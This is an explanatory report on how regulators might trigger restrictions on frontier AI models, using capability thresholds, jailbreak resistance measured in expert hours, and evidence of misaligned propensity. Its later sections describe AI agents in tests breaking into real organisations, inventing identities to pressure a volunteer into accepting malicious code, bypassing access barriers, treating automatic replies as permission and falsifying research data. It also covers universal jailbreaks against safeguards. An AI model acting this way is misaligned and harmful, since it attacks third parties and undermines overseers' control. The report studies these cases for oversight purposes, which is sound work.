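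Suppose that criminals who want to shut down a power company have to find a flaw in its software, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), spread through the network and take over the control systems. Experts put their chances at these steps, without AI, at 50%, 20%, 50% and 40%. The chance that the whole attack works is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.02$$

or 2%. If the acceptable limit is 5% and the model helps only with exploits, the danger level is the point at which it raises that step from 20% to 50%. But a model that raised all four chances by just a quarter would bring the total to 4.9%, so testing one skill at a time can miss a model that is moderately useful at everything. The experts also have to guess which test score corresponds to a 50% chance for real criminals, and they have almost no data to check the guess against.

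The alert level has to be lower than the danger level, so that the developer has time to prepare. If $D$ is the danger level on a test, $g$ the fastest plausible gain in points per month, $m$ the months between tests and $w$ the months needed to put safeguards in place, the alert level is

$$A = D - g\,(m + w)$$

If the danger level is 60 points, scores rise by 5 points a month, the developer tests every two months and safeguards take four months to prepare, the alert level is 30. If scores rise twice as fast, the alert level falls to zero and every model triggers an alert. The developer would then have to test more often or prepare its safeguards in advance.

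### How developers write their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the company's two levels for chemical and biological weapons.

| Area | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
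| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself when connected to equipment |
| OpenAI, AI research | High: is worth a strong mid-career engineering assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Critical: fully automates AI research and so can improve itself |
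| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | CB-1: meaningfully helps someone with basic training make a known weapon | CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon |

OpenAI will not release a model rated High until it has safeguards against the matching harm. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has at least specified what adequate safeguards would be.

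OpenAI links these levels to test scores by setting "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are results on automated tests that would suggest a model has reached a level. An internal committee reviews high scores and can ask for deeper testing by experts. It then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. Scores therefore work more like a bank supervisor's watch list than like PCA, because a high score leads to a review but does not itself impose a restriction.

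OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. It did this for biology in June 2025. By its own later account, it added security controls and expanded testing as its models approached the High threshold.

OpenAI defines the Critical level for AI research by either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, sustained for several months. After three months at that pace, the company would already have built about three more generations of models. The lagging indicator could confirm that research had accelerated, but a company that waited for it before designing safeguards would be starting late.

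### How much time the gap bought

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. In early August, it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra its first Critical model. This was 210 days after the first High model and about 25 days after the August warning.

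In the earlier example of a hacking test with monthly reporting, the delays in reporting, deciding and enforcing totaled 85 days. With the same delays, a supervisor who started at High would have finished about 125 days before Critical, and one who started with the August warning would have finished 60 days late.

OpenAI made limited use of the seven months. In 2025 it had said it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, though one of its models might already have reached that level. The company had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February, but it had not finished deciding what Critical would require.

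These dates are only a rough measure of how fast ability grew. OpenAI decides when to declare a level, and labeling a model High as a precaution makes the gap look longer than it was. Astra also had its abilities before OpenAI finished assessing them on 1 September.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, provides an independent measure. It built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. A model first completed all 32 in April 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May. The first success came about five months before OpenAI declared Astra Critical.

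The apparent doubling in a month is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with a constant success rate of 45% would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt trials, and six times or more in another quarter. But even the April result might have justified an alarm. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, provided that no defender notices the failures.

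Long tests like this one can also give a false sense of safety for some time and then change quickly. If a model has the same independent chance $q$ of passing each step, its chance of finishing all 32 is $q^{32}$:

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---:|---:|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

If a model's success rate on each step of a long attack rises from 80% to 90%, the number of attacks it completes barely changes, while a rise from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles that number. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a supervisor should still base the alert level on how many steps a model completes, because the number of completed attacks stays near zero until the model can nearly carry out a whole attack.

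### What OpenAI did at the Critical level

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra broadly, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. At first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work.

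OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the early evidence about Astra and an incident in July as reasons for the pause. In that incident, AI agents taking part in one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell whether the evidence about Astra alone would have led to a pause.

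The promise to halt development was also weaker than it appears, because it applied only once OpenAI had decided that a model was Critical. By the time OpenAI announced that decision about Astra, it also considered the safeguards sufficient. There is no sign that OpenAI delayed the decision on purpose, and it was gathering evidence in the meantime. But a company that decides for itself when it has crossed a threshold can wait to say so until its safeguards are ready. A public supervisor would need to set a deadline for the decision or apply the restriction from the first credible warning.

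Since the summer, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before release to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November to January. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company's chief executive called this a precaution and said no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. Neither company attributed its decision to a model crossing a capability threshold.

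### Tests that models outgrow

A test no longer shows the limit of a model's ability once the model passes nearly all of it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training, which would inflate the score, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. During this test, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then watched it break into a well-defended browser and operating system, and their assessment contributed to the Critical decision.

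Scores also understate progress as they approach the maximum. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test measures how many of 1,829 published software flaws a model can find. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them in November, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The score rose by about 8 points, but the number of missed flaws fell from about 342 to 190. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had found in Mozilla's code. This comparison is with Mythos 5.1 rather than Opus 5.5, but it suggests that the gain in practical use may be larger than the gain in score.

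METR, a research organisation that tests models for developers and the public, tries to avoid a fixed maximum by measuring the length of tasks. It records how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person $t$ hours, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 4-hour tasks 80% of the time.

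To estimate $h$, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail many of them. In May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, because the best models had reached the limit of what those tasks could measure. If a trigger were set at 40 hours, a working week, METR could not reliably tell whether a model had reached it until it had built longer tasks. A skilled person has to spend days completing each of these tasks to establish its length.

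### Scoring rules and weak testing

METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule, and did not consider the figures robust. A trigger set at 40 hours would have been met under two of the rules but not the third. A supervisor therefore has to fix the scoring rule as well as the threshold before anyone sees the result. Otherwise, the developer will have an obvious reason to argue for the rule that gives a lower figure.

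Poor testing can also make a model look less capable than it is. A model may fail because the tester phrased the task badly or gave it the wrong tools, where a more patient criminal might succeed. OpenAI tries to reduce this error by testing versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests and by giving them the best available tools, but it still treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what people could get the model to do. When better tools appear, an old model can cross a threshold without further training, so a supervisor needs the power to order a new test of a model already in use.

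Anthropic had this difficulty when it asked teams of experts to use Mythos 5.2 on biology tasks. The teams reported significant operational problems, which the company attributed partly to the products and tools around the model. Uncertainty also increases when models behave differently in response to signs of a test, and Mythos 5.2 generated text about possibly being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did.

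### When a high score does not mean real-world help

A model can give impressive answers without making a weapon easier to build. Laboratory work takes manual skill, equipment and the patience to repeat failed steps, and a written exam tests none of them. In 2025, researchers ran a randomized trial in which 153 people attempted biology tasks in a laboratory, some with help from the AI models available that summer. The work was completed by 5.2% of those with AI help and 6.6% of those without it.

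The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about whether they helped modestly. The two groups were about equal in size, so those percentages come to four people in one group and five in the other. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not. The models tested are also more than a year old, and Anthropic judges that its current ones can meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon.

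Anthropic's expert exercise used a current model but gave weaker evidence of cause and effect. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results. One group worked on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of its 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Another group worked on rare earths, and 14 of its 16 participants said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days in the exercise with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

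Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 remained below CB-2. The blogger agrees, but objects that nobody outside the company knows what result would have reached that threshold. For a trigger, the lack of a public threshold matters more than whether the judgement was right. The estimated time saved nearly doubled between two models released less than two months apart, and without a number fixed in advance, the company could call each such increase modest.

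### Disputed and proposed thresholds since October

The threshold closest to being crossed in November concerned AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development. Shortly before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its threshold for automated research.

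thezvi argues that METR's estimate leaves no basis for confidence in that decision. The estimate refers to a newer internal model, so it does not apply directly to Mythos 5.2, though he considers the two fairly close in ability. The uncertainty is the more serious problem, since a measurement that could be as high as 3 cannot show that the true figure is below 2. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Under the same standard of proof, METR's estimate would have been enough to trigger at least precautionary measures at Anthropic.

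Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. Thresholds should change when testers learn more, but a company should not be the sole approver of a change to a threshold that its next model may be about to reach.

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed thresholds that would apply to the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing them on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

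$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

The text has $N$ words or parts of words, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. A developer can calculate perplexity during training, much earlier than it can test the finished model's hacking skills.

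Perplexity measures general ability rather than any particular danger. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Compute thresholds also miss these improvements, as reasoning models showed. OpenAI has published perplexity figures, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot check them. As a trigger, perplexity would be most useful for deciding when a developer must run more specific tests.

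### Does ability always come before harm?

A model must have a dangerous ability before anyone can use that ability to cause harm. This is the best argument for capability triggers, and bank capital has no such logical guarantee. But the guarantee applies to the model's actual ability, and a measured score can lag behind that if the test is too easy, too weak or too late.

The break-in at Hugging Face only partly fits the argument. OpenAI had treated its leading models as High in cyber for about five months by then, so the lower threshold gave warning. But it had not yet declared any model Critical, the level at which it promised full safeguards during development. A supervisor who reserved the strictest controls on training for the higher level would have imposed them after the break-in.

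Koessler and colleagues raise a different objection. Developers setting thresholds have mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, and much less often how likely that is. The likelihood also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. A simple estimate of the number of successful attacks is

$$\text{successful attacks} = n \times a \times s$$

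where $n$ is the number of users, $a$ the share who attempt an attack and $s$ the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose a model has 100 million users, one in ten million attempts a serious attack, and 30% of attempts succeed. The result is three successful attacks. If the developer limits the same model to 1,000 users, the expected number falls to 0.00003, even before counting any benefit from vetting them. A capability test bears only on $s$, so a trigger based on it would treat the two cases alike.

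Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, but only approved organisations can use Mythos 5.2. Restricting both equally because they share a test score would make little sense.

Yet the number of users and their intentions can change much faster than a model's ability. A thief who copies the model's weights can remove its safeguards and pass it to anyone, and the estimate for 1,000 careful users then no longer applies. Koessler and colleagues themselves recommend capability thresholds as the main trigger for now. A high score is therefore enough reason to require secure storage of the weights and an independent inspection, which cost little if the model turns out not to be dangerous. Permission to offer the model to the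 public should depend on how well its safeguards work.

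## Safeguard strength as a buffer

A capability test shows what a model could do if someone misused it. The resulting harm also depends on safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and access limits, which stop people from using the model's dangerous abilities. Safeguards absorb attempts at misuse roughly as a bank's capital absorbs losses. A regulator could watch the margin between a model's danger and its protection, and act when that margin gets thin. The margin can shrink because the model has become more capable or because someone has found a way around its safeguards, and a capability score reflects only the first change.

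### Pairing danger with protection

Campos and colleagues come close to proposing this trigger. Their framework pairs a key risk indicator, which measures danger, with a key control indicator, which measures protection. A score on a hacking test is a risk indicator, while the number of conversations per month that get past the safeguards is a control indicator. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a set of hacking exercises must be protected at level 3 of a published security scale, which is meant to keep the risk of roughly $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

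If the developer can't reach the required protection, it must pause development. Campos and colleagues expect developers to have few effective safeguards against the worst risks, so developers' main control is over how capable they let their models become. Similarly, a bank that can't raise capital has to shrink its lending.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed plan for models that customers use over the internet. A hypothetical developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards for as long as the model is in use. The developer converts the team's results into an estimate of yearly harm, and strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimate exceeds a limit. The plan is for developers, but a supervisor could use the same estimate as a trigger.

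Mehta's scheme would count testing hours, which measure the testers' effort, whereas a red team's results show how much effort an attacker would need.

### A ratio of protection to danger

These ideas can be combined into something like a capital ratio:

$$B = \frac{H}{H_{\text{req}}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of expert hours needed to defeat the safeguards, and $H_{\text{req}}$ is the number required at the model's level of capability. If $H/H_{\text{req}}$ is below 1, the safeguards are too weak for the model.

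The requirement depends on how many people want to cause harm, how likely they are to succeed and how soon they give up. Suppose that $A$ people a year try to use a model for a severe attack, and that a share $s$ of them would succeed if it had no safeguards. Their patience averages $\tau$ expert hours and follows an exponential distribution, so a share $e^{-H/\tau}$ will persist long enough to defeat the safeguards. To keep the expected number of successful attacks per year at or below a limit $T$, the developer needs

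$$A\,s\,e^{-H/\tau} \le T \quad\Rightarrow\quad H_{\text{req}} = \tau \ln\frac{A\,s}{T}$$

Let $A$ be 100 and $T$ be 0.1, or one successful attack per decade. The attackers are novices who will spend 20 hours on average but work at a tenth of an expert's speed, so $\tau$ is 2 expert hours. The developer releases four models in a year, and experts need 7 hours to defeat the safeguards on each.

| Model | Attackers who would succeed without safeguards | Hours required | Ratio | Expected successful attacks per year |
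|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 1% | 4.6 | 1.52 | 0.03 |
| April | 2% | 6.0 | 1.17 | 0.06 |
| July | 5% | 7.8 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| October | 10% | 9.2 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

The safeguards have not weakened since January, but by July they are no longer strong enough. A trigger set at 1 would fire in July, and one set at 1.25 would fire in April, about 91 days earlier. If reporting, deciding and enforcing took 85 days, as in the earlier hacking example, the April trigger would leave the supervisor about six days to spare.

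The result is very sensitive to the attackers' patience, which nobody can measure well. If attackers were willing to spend twice as long on average before giving up, the required hours would double and the January model would already fail. A well-funded group might not give up at all.

Clymer and colleagues use a fuller model, in which experts estimate how long attackers will persist and how their chance of success grows with time. Safeguards delay that growth:

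$$p_{\text{protected}}(t + E(t)) = p_{\text{unprotected}}(t)$$

where $E(t)$ is the extra time an attacker must spend to get the help that an unprotected model would give in $t$ hours. If the safeguards add 300 hours to an attack that would otherwise take 200, someone willing to spend only 400 hours never finishes. The developer then subtracts the harm that would have occurred without the model. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and apply it only to novices with less than $30,000 to spend.

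### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published the most useful measurements of safeguard strength. Its testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which UK AISI published in December 2025, says the testers had found one for every system they had tested. For requests related to biological misuse, finding one took 10 minutes of expert work on one leading model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later, about 40 times as long.

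That is real progress, but the two times are not directly comparable, because the testers defeated the older model with a method that was already public and had to invent a new one for the newer model. If someone published the new method and the developer did not fix the weakness, the next attacker might need only minutes. In the worked example, a drop from 7 hours to 10 minutes would cut the April model's ratio from 1.17 to 0.03.

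*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes similar gaps across models and subjects. Davies, who works on these tests at UK AISI, calls the time needed a "pretty rough metric". The table includes his figures and a 2026 test of the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as reported by The Decoder.

| System and type of request | Expert time to defeat the safeguards |
|---|---:|
| Earlier leading model, biology | 10 minutes |
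| Leading model six months later, biology | Over 7 hours |
| One model, biology | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes to 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | 6 hours |

More capable models do not automatically have stronger safeguards. In a public competition, differences in models' scores on a general science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. UK AISI attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to the money and effort that developers put into them. Without that investment, the hours of attack that safeguards must withstand can rise with each new model while the hours needed to defeat them stay the same, as in the worked example.

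Developers' own tests often give more reassuring results. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes bounty programmes that pay outsiders to find weaknesses. It also says that a set of Anthropic's filters withstood universal jailbreaks through thousands of hours of red-teaming. Anthropic had US and UK government testers examine several versions of its safeguards, and Davies says his team found attacks on the filters and helped fix them. The two sets of tests may have covered different versions, but many hours without a successful attack don't prove that no weakness exists.

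Anthropic similarly reported in 2026 that government, private and internal testers spent thousands of hours testing Claude Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak.

A total like this can't go straight into the ratio, because it is the combined time of many people who failed. Suppose that testers find weaknesses at a constant average rate, and that 3,000 hours of work produce none. The supervisor can then be 95% confident only that the average time to find one is at least about 1,000 hours:

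$$e^{-3000/m} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 1{,}000$$

At that rate, 100,000 customers who each spent an hour trying would find about one weakness, even if they were only a hundredth as productive as the testers. One may be enough, since the finder can share it.

### Where the comparison with capital breaks down

A bank can use a dollar of capital to cover a loss on any loan, but protection against biological misuse doesn't stop a cyberattack. A supervisor would therefore need a separate ratio for each kind of harm and should act on the lowest. Averaging 5 hours for biology and 10 minutes for everything else would give about two and a half hours, which would hide how weak the safeguards outside biology are.

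Capital also shrinks in proportion to losses, so a bank with $10 million of capital that loses $1 million still has $9 million. But a safeguard can block a million attempts without weakening, and then one general method can defeat it for every customer at once. Such a failure is more like a run on deposits than a series of bad loans, and capital ratios gave no useful warning of the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

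The measurement also depends on the testers' skill, because weak testers take longer and so make a safeguard look stronger. Davies says that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defences have improved, so an unchanged model might get a lower figure on a second test. A supervisor could correct for this by having the same testers attack an unchanged older model in each round, to see how much their skill had improved.

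Testers need good access and a reason to succeed. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, as well as models with some protections removed. Clymer and colleagues propose paying the red team large sums for each success and barring its members from owning shares in the developer. But UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A trigger would give developers a reason to choose more lenient testers or limit their access, so a supervisor would need a legal right to appoint its own testers.

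Models with public weights are the hardest case. Anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate filters, and the developer can't restore these safeguards on downloaded copies. The ratio then stays close to zero. A supervisor can use the ratio only before the weights are published, by measuring the model without safeguards.

Open models also limit how long strong safeguards on closed models can help. UK AISI cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. Good safeguards on the leading models may therefore give society less than a year to prepare for a new danger, for example by fixing software flaws. UK AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

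### Layers, account bans and repairs

Developers can respond that they use several safeguards, but how much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attempts. Suppose a filter and refusal training each stop 90% of harmful attempts. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attempts get past both, but if the same attempts fool both, 10% do. Extra layers are one reason the time needed to defeat the best biology safeguards rose from minutes to hours. However, UK AISI still defeated every system, which shows that a single method can get through several layers.

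Monitoring accounts makes the search for a weakness slower and riskier. Clymer and colleagues would let the red team keep working after an offence that would normally lead to a ban, but add the time needed to get a new account to the team's total. A second team would measure that time by trying to get past the developer's identity checks. If a search led to ten bans and each new account took five hours to get, the bans would add 50 hours. This delay mainly affects the person who discovers the method, because someone who copies a method that works the first time may never be banned.

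Repairing safeguards quickly is a better response to copying. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours, pays for reports of new weaknesses, and buys methods of defeating the safeguards on the black market once a novice could afford them. A supervisor could also track those prices, since a falling price would suggest that the safeguards had become easier to defeat.

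But a repair has to work before a supervisor lifts a restriction. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after UK AISI defeated them, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. If a trigger had restricted the model, the supervisor should have kept the restriction until testers had attacked the repaired version. Similarly, a bank that has run short of capital has to show that it has raised more, not just announce a plan to do so.

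### Gradual erosion and sudden loss

The ratio is a leading indicator when rising capability slowly erodes the margin. A developer can test the next model's abilities and safeguards before release, and Campos and colleagues suggest using scaling laws to predict, before training begins, which danger thresholds a model will cross. A supervisor could then require stronger safeguards months ahead.

A sudden loss gives no such warning, because the ratio may look healthy until the day someone finds a general method. Whether a supervisor still has time to act depends on how long an attack takes. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak abruptly made all the safeguards useless. Novices needed time to complete their attacks, so the estimated risk took three months to exceed the limit. A developer that responded within a month would have had about two months to spare:

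$$U = 90 - 30 = 60 \text{ days}$$

If attackers kept the method secret for 45 days before the developer noticed, only 15 days would remain. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack or when they start. That seems optimistic, because attackers might hurry to use a published method before the developer fixes it. A month is too long for attacks that take only a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem unsolved.

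The US government acted much faster in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that on 12 June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, effective immediately. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* attributes the ban to a jailbreak, though Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal one. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, but the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the requests at issue, but the filter also rejected harmless programming tasks more often.

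The episode shows that a restriction on a hosted model can take effect almost immediately, which removes one of the longest delays in the usable-lead-time formula. However, because of too little preparation, an order aimed at some customers shut out all of them. To respond to sudden losses, a supervisor would need authority to order an immediate suspension once testers confirm a general method. It could also require developers to build controls in advance that switch off only the dangerous functions or limit them to customers whose identity they have already checked.

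## Evidence that a model tends to misbehave

Filters and identity checks protect mainly against customers who want to misuse a model, so a developer with good ones can still run a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. A model's propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice, rather than what it is able to do. A propensity is misaligned if it leads the model to act against the intentions of its developer or user, for example by attacking computers outside its assignment, switching off a monitor or reporting unfinished work as done. Testers gathered a lot of evidence about such propensities in 2026, some of it conflicting.

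### Why a bad tendency could show early

A model may overstep its permissions in small ways long before it is able to do severe damage. A simple estimate of the number of severe events per year is

$$\text{severe events} = n \times r \times k$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $r$ the share in which the model does something forbidden, and $k$ the chance that a forbidden act causes severe harm. Suppose AI agents carry out 10 million tasks a year and overstep in one of every 10,000, and that one forbidden act in a million is severe. The agents then commit 1,000 forbidden acts a year, but the expected number of severe events is only 0.001. If growing ability raises $k$ tenfold every six months, that number reaches one a year after 18 months. A supervisor who acts on the lesser acts has a year and a half to prepare.

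Measuring $r$ gives no advance warning if it changes from one model to the next, and developers train their models specifically to change it. A low $r$ in today's model therefore doesn't guarantee a low $r$ in its successor, and further training may reduce a high one.

Evidence about $r$ comes from three sources. Testers can construct a situation that tempts a model to misbehave, repeat it thousands of times and vary one condition at a time, but the model may notice that the situation is artificial. Developers can search records of training and of their own staff's use of the model. These records contain real work, but outsiders rarely see them. Real incidents prove that a model can behave badly outside a test, but they are few, and by the time one occurs, someone may already have been hurt.

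### The July runs with live internet access

One of the clearest real events happened in July 2026, while UK AISI was running a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. The agents were supposed to attack simulated networks, and they had live internet access so that they could download tools. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

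In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

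Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are less reliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions were part of a single line of activity. A trigger would register 19 events if it counted actions, 10 if it counted runs, and only a few if it counted connected episodes.

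The other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 runs. This is only weak reassurance, because each model had about nine runs, and a model that oversteps in 21% of runs would have about a 12% chance of completing nine without overstepping.

The conditions made misbehaviour more likely. The instructions listed the networks that agents could attack but, as OpenAI points out, did not explain how agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. These conditions cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

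### Simulated attacks on outside targets

UK AISI then built a simulation based on attacks like these, in which a second language model generates the result of every action, so the agent cannot affect real systems. The agent faces a hard hacking challenge that earlier attempts failed to solve, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. UK AISI had again switched off the filters meant to block such activity.

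OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, gives other figures from the institute's testing. Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% and the 29.2% may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting.

The thirtyfold drop is good news for ordinary use, where a developer can write clear instructions. It also means that $r$ depends on the instructions a model is given, so a trigger based on $r$ has to specify the instructions along with the score.

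Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A count of completed attacks doesn't distinguish a model that asks first from one that doesn't, although a model that asks is easier to supervise.

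The rise from 0% to 29.2% over three models could partly reflect greater skill, because completing an attack takes ability as well as inclination. But the institute also found that Astra engaged in a range of other unsanctioned activity more often than its predecessors. For a trigger, attempts are a better measure of propensity than completed attacks, because a model that always tries but lacks the skill to succeed could be followed by one that has it.

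### Tests that point the other way

OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra misbehaves much less than GPT-5.6 Sol. The first six rows of the table come from the system card, and the last row comes from the UK simulation.

| What the testers counted | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Substantial attacks on a planted, off-limits target during very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
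| Attempts to get around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Harmful unintended outcomes in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Obeying improper instructions found on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed internal coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
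| Completed attacks on out-of-scope software | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI designed the planted-target test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and says it did not train Astra on imitations of the test. Astra's rate of zero is therefore some evidence that the model learned a general lesson from penalties for cheating on other tasks. But the test has only two planted targets, and OpenAI warns that it is limited evidence of behavior in other situations. The score also depends on the settings. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts Sol's rate at 48% on what appears to be the same test, while the 55.4% figure is for when the model reasons for as long as it can.

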